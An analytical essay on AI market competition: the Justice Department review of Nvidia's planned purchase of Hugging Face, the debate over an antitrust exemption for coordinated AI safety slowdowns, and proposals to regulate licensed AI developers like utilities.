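Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for about $12.93 billion. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* reports that, by Nvidia's count, the site has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they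 also bought its networking equipment.

Hugging Face barely competes with Nvidia, so the merger wouldn't remove a seller of chips. The concern is that Nvidia could make models run or appear less well with other companies' chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all of them (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*). It also has a financial reason to help open-weight developers, since anyone who runs their models needs chips, but that doesn't give it a reason to treat its rival AMD fairly.

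In September 2026 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on a hotel booking site's purchase of a flight booking site because the deal would have entrenched the buyer's dominant position, even though it would have raised its market share by less than one percentage point. The same argument would also suit the Hugging Face deal. Hugging Face may be too small for automatic EU review, but Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) explains that national authorities can sometimes call in such deals for review beforehand or treat a dominant company's purchase as an abuse afterwards.

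In the United States, the government's closeness to Nvidia complicates the review. The president urged Nvidia's board to take back its chief executive and has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, and his administration must decide whether to sue. NDTV found no sign that he was involved in the inquiry. If he were, the states would offer some protection because they can sue separately. California and 11 other states sued to stop Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had closed its review, and they won concessions, according to Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026).

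The deal matters more if advanced AI is limited to a few states. Open-weight models, which most people find through this one site, limit what the licensed developers can charge. A government that wanted to restrict these models could press the site's owner to remove them, and Nvidia would find it hard to refuse because it needs export licences. The Justice Department has reportedly asked about competitors, not about this risk.

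### The request for an exemption

Anthropic is the main company requesting an antitrust exemption, because Amodei wants developers to be free to agree on safety standards and speed. OpenAI thinks a waiver is unnecessary and had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks without one, according to Business Today.

The argument for coordination is that developers may all want to slow down but fear doing so alone. Suppose two developers would each gain 10 if both spent three more months on testing. If only one tests, it gains 4 and its rival gains 15. If both rush, each gains 8. Each gains more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 8 instead of 10. An enforceable agreement to test would give each developer 10 and the public safer models.

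The same numbers apply to two shops that would like to agree not to cut prices. A joint slowdown could also save the companies a lot of money. If it cut Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure by a tenth, Anthropic would save nearly $1 billion a quarter while its customers kept paying for older models. An agreement made out of sincere concern for safety could therefore still work as a cartel.

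American courts don't let companies justify a cartel on grounds of safety. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. In 2014 the antitrust agencies told companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, but that statement doesn't settle whether AI developers may agree on when to release models.

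Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred government regulation in advance. Companies have less guidance than before, because the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared in 2026. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, according to Mondaq.

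A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff shows how narrow an exemption from competition law could be. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers have added it to the annual defence bill. The exemption would cover the talks OpenAI describes, but not Amodei's agreed limits on speed.

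A private lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Public support for Amodei's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, because each company could decide on its own to follow him.

A law that directly limited the pace of AI development would achieve more than an antitrust exemption. Companies obeying a statute haven't made an agreement with each other, so they would need no waiver and would still have to compete on price. A statute would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies from the European Commission, which could still treat a joint slowdown as a cartel if it affected customers in Europe.

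### Regulating licensed companies like utilities

Governments that limit the number of railways or electricity companies usually regulate them instead of relying on competition. Goldstein and Salib argue against such rules for AI companies, partly because the leaders face competition from the companies behind them. A regime that limits advanced AI to a few states could remove that competition. They also argue that some market power encourages innovation, as a patent does.

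Licensed AI companies could have a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) proposes non-discriminatory access to data, computing power and models, based on the rules that stopped broadband companies from blocking websites. Such a duty would have made OpenAI justify its plan to drop Cursor. It would have to allow refusals for security reasons, so it would need published criteria for them and an independent body to hear appeals.

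A duty to supply does little for customers if the company can charge any price. Regulators could cap prices, but if they set the cap to give the company a fair return on its investment, they would reward it for building too many data centres. They would also need to guess the cost of a service that changes every few months.

Requiring the same price everywhere could hurt the foreign customers it is meant to protect. Suppose a single licensed company has a unit cost of 20 and sells to a rich country that buys 100 minus the price and a poor one that buys 50 minus the price. If it may charge different prices, it charges 60 in the rich country and 35 in the poor one. If it must charge one price, its best choice is 60, which earns 1,600 from the rich country and sells nothing in the poor one. The best price that would keep both countries as customers, 47.5, earns only about 1,513. A rule that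 foreign customers must pay no more than American ones would avoid this, because the company could still charge less abroad.

Separation would forbid one company to own chips, cloud services and models together. In 1906 Congress similarly barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because they could overcharge rival producers for transport. But Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's move into chips created a competitor to Nvidia. Strict separation would take that competitor out of the chip market, which has the fewest competitors of the three. A narrower rule could let Google design chips while requiring its cloud business to treat other developers as well as it treats Gemini.

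Licences could also expire, so that companies had to compete for them again. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a government which wants only one supplier can still let companies bid to become that supplier. Customers gain if the licence goes to the company that offers them the lowest price, but if it goes to whoever pays the government most, the winner will charge a high price and the home treasury will collect the rent.

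The economist Oliver Williamson showed in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) how the second kind of auction can fail. Oakland, California, awarded a cable television franchise to the lowest bidder, which fell behind schedule and then got the city to relax the terms. Replacing the company would have been slow and embarrassing for the city. An AI developer would be harder to replace, since a defence ministry might depend on its models and an unlicensed challenger couldn't legally have trained a rival model.

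Governments could reduce that problem by licensing several companies and letting newcomers train and test models in a supervised data centre before the next round of bidding. They could also score bids partly on what each company promises foreign customers, such as prices, notice before withdrawing service, and consent to be sued in those customers' courts. Officials in the licensing state would still choose the winners, so excluded countries would need a treaty that gave them a say in the scoring.
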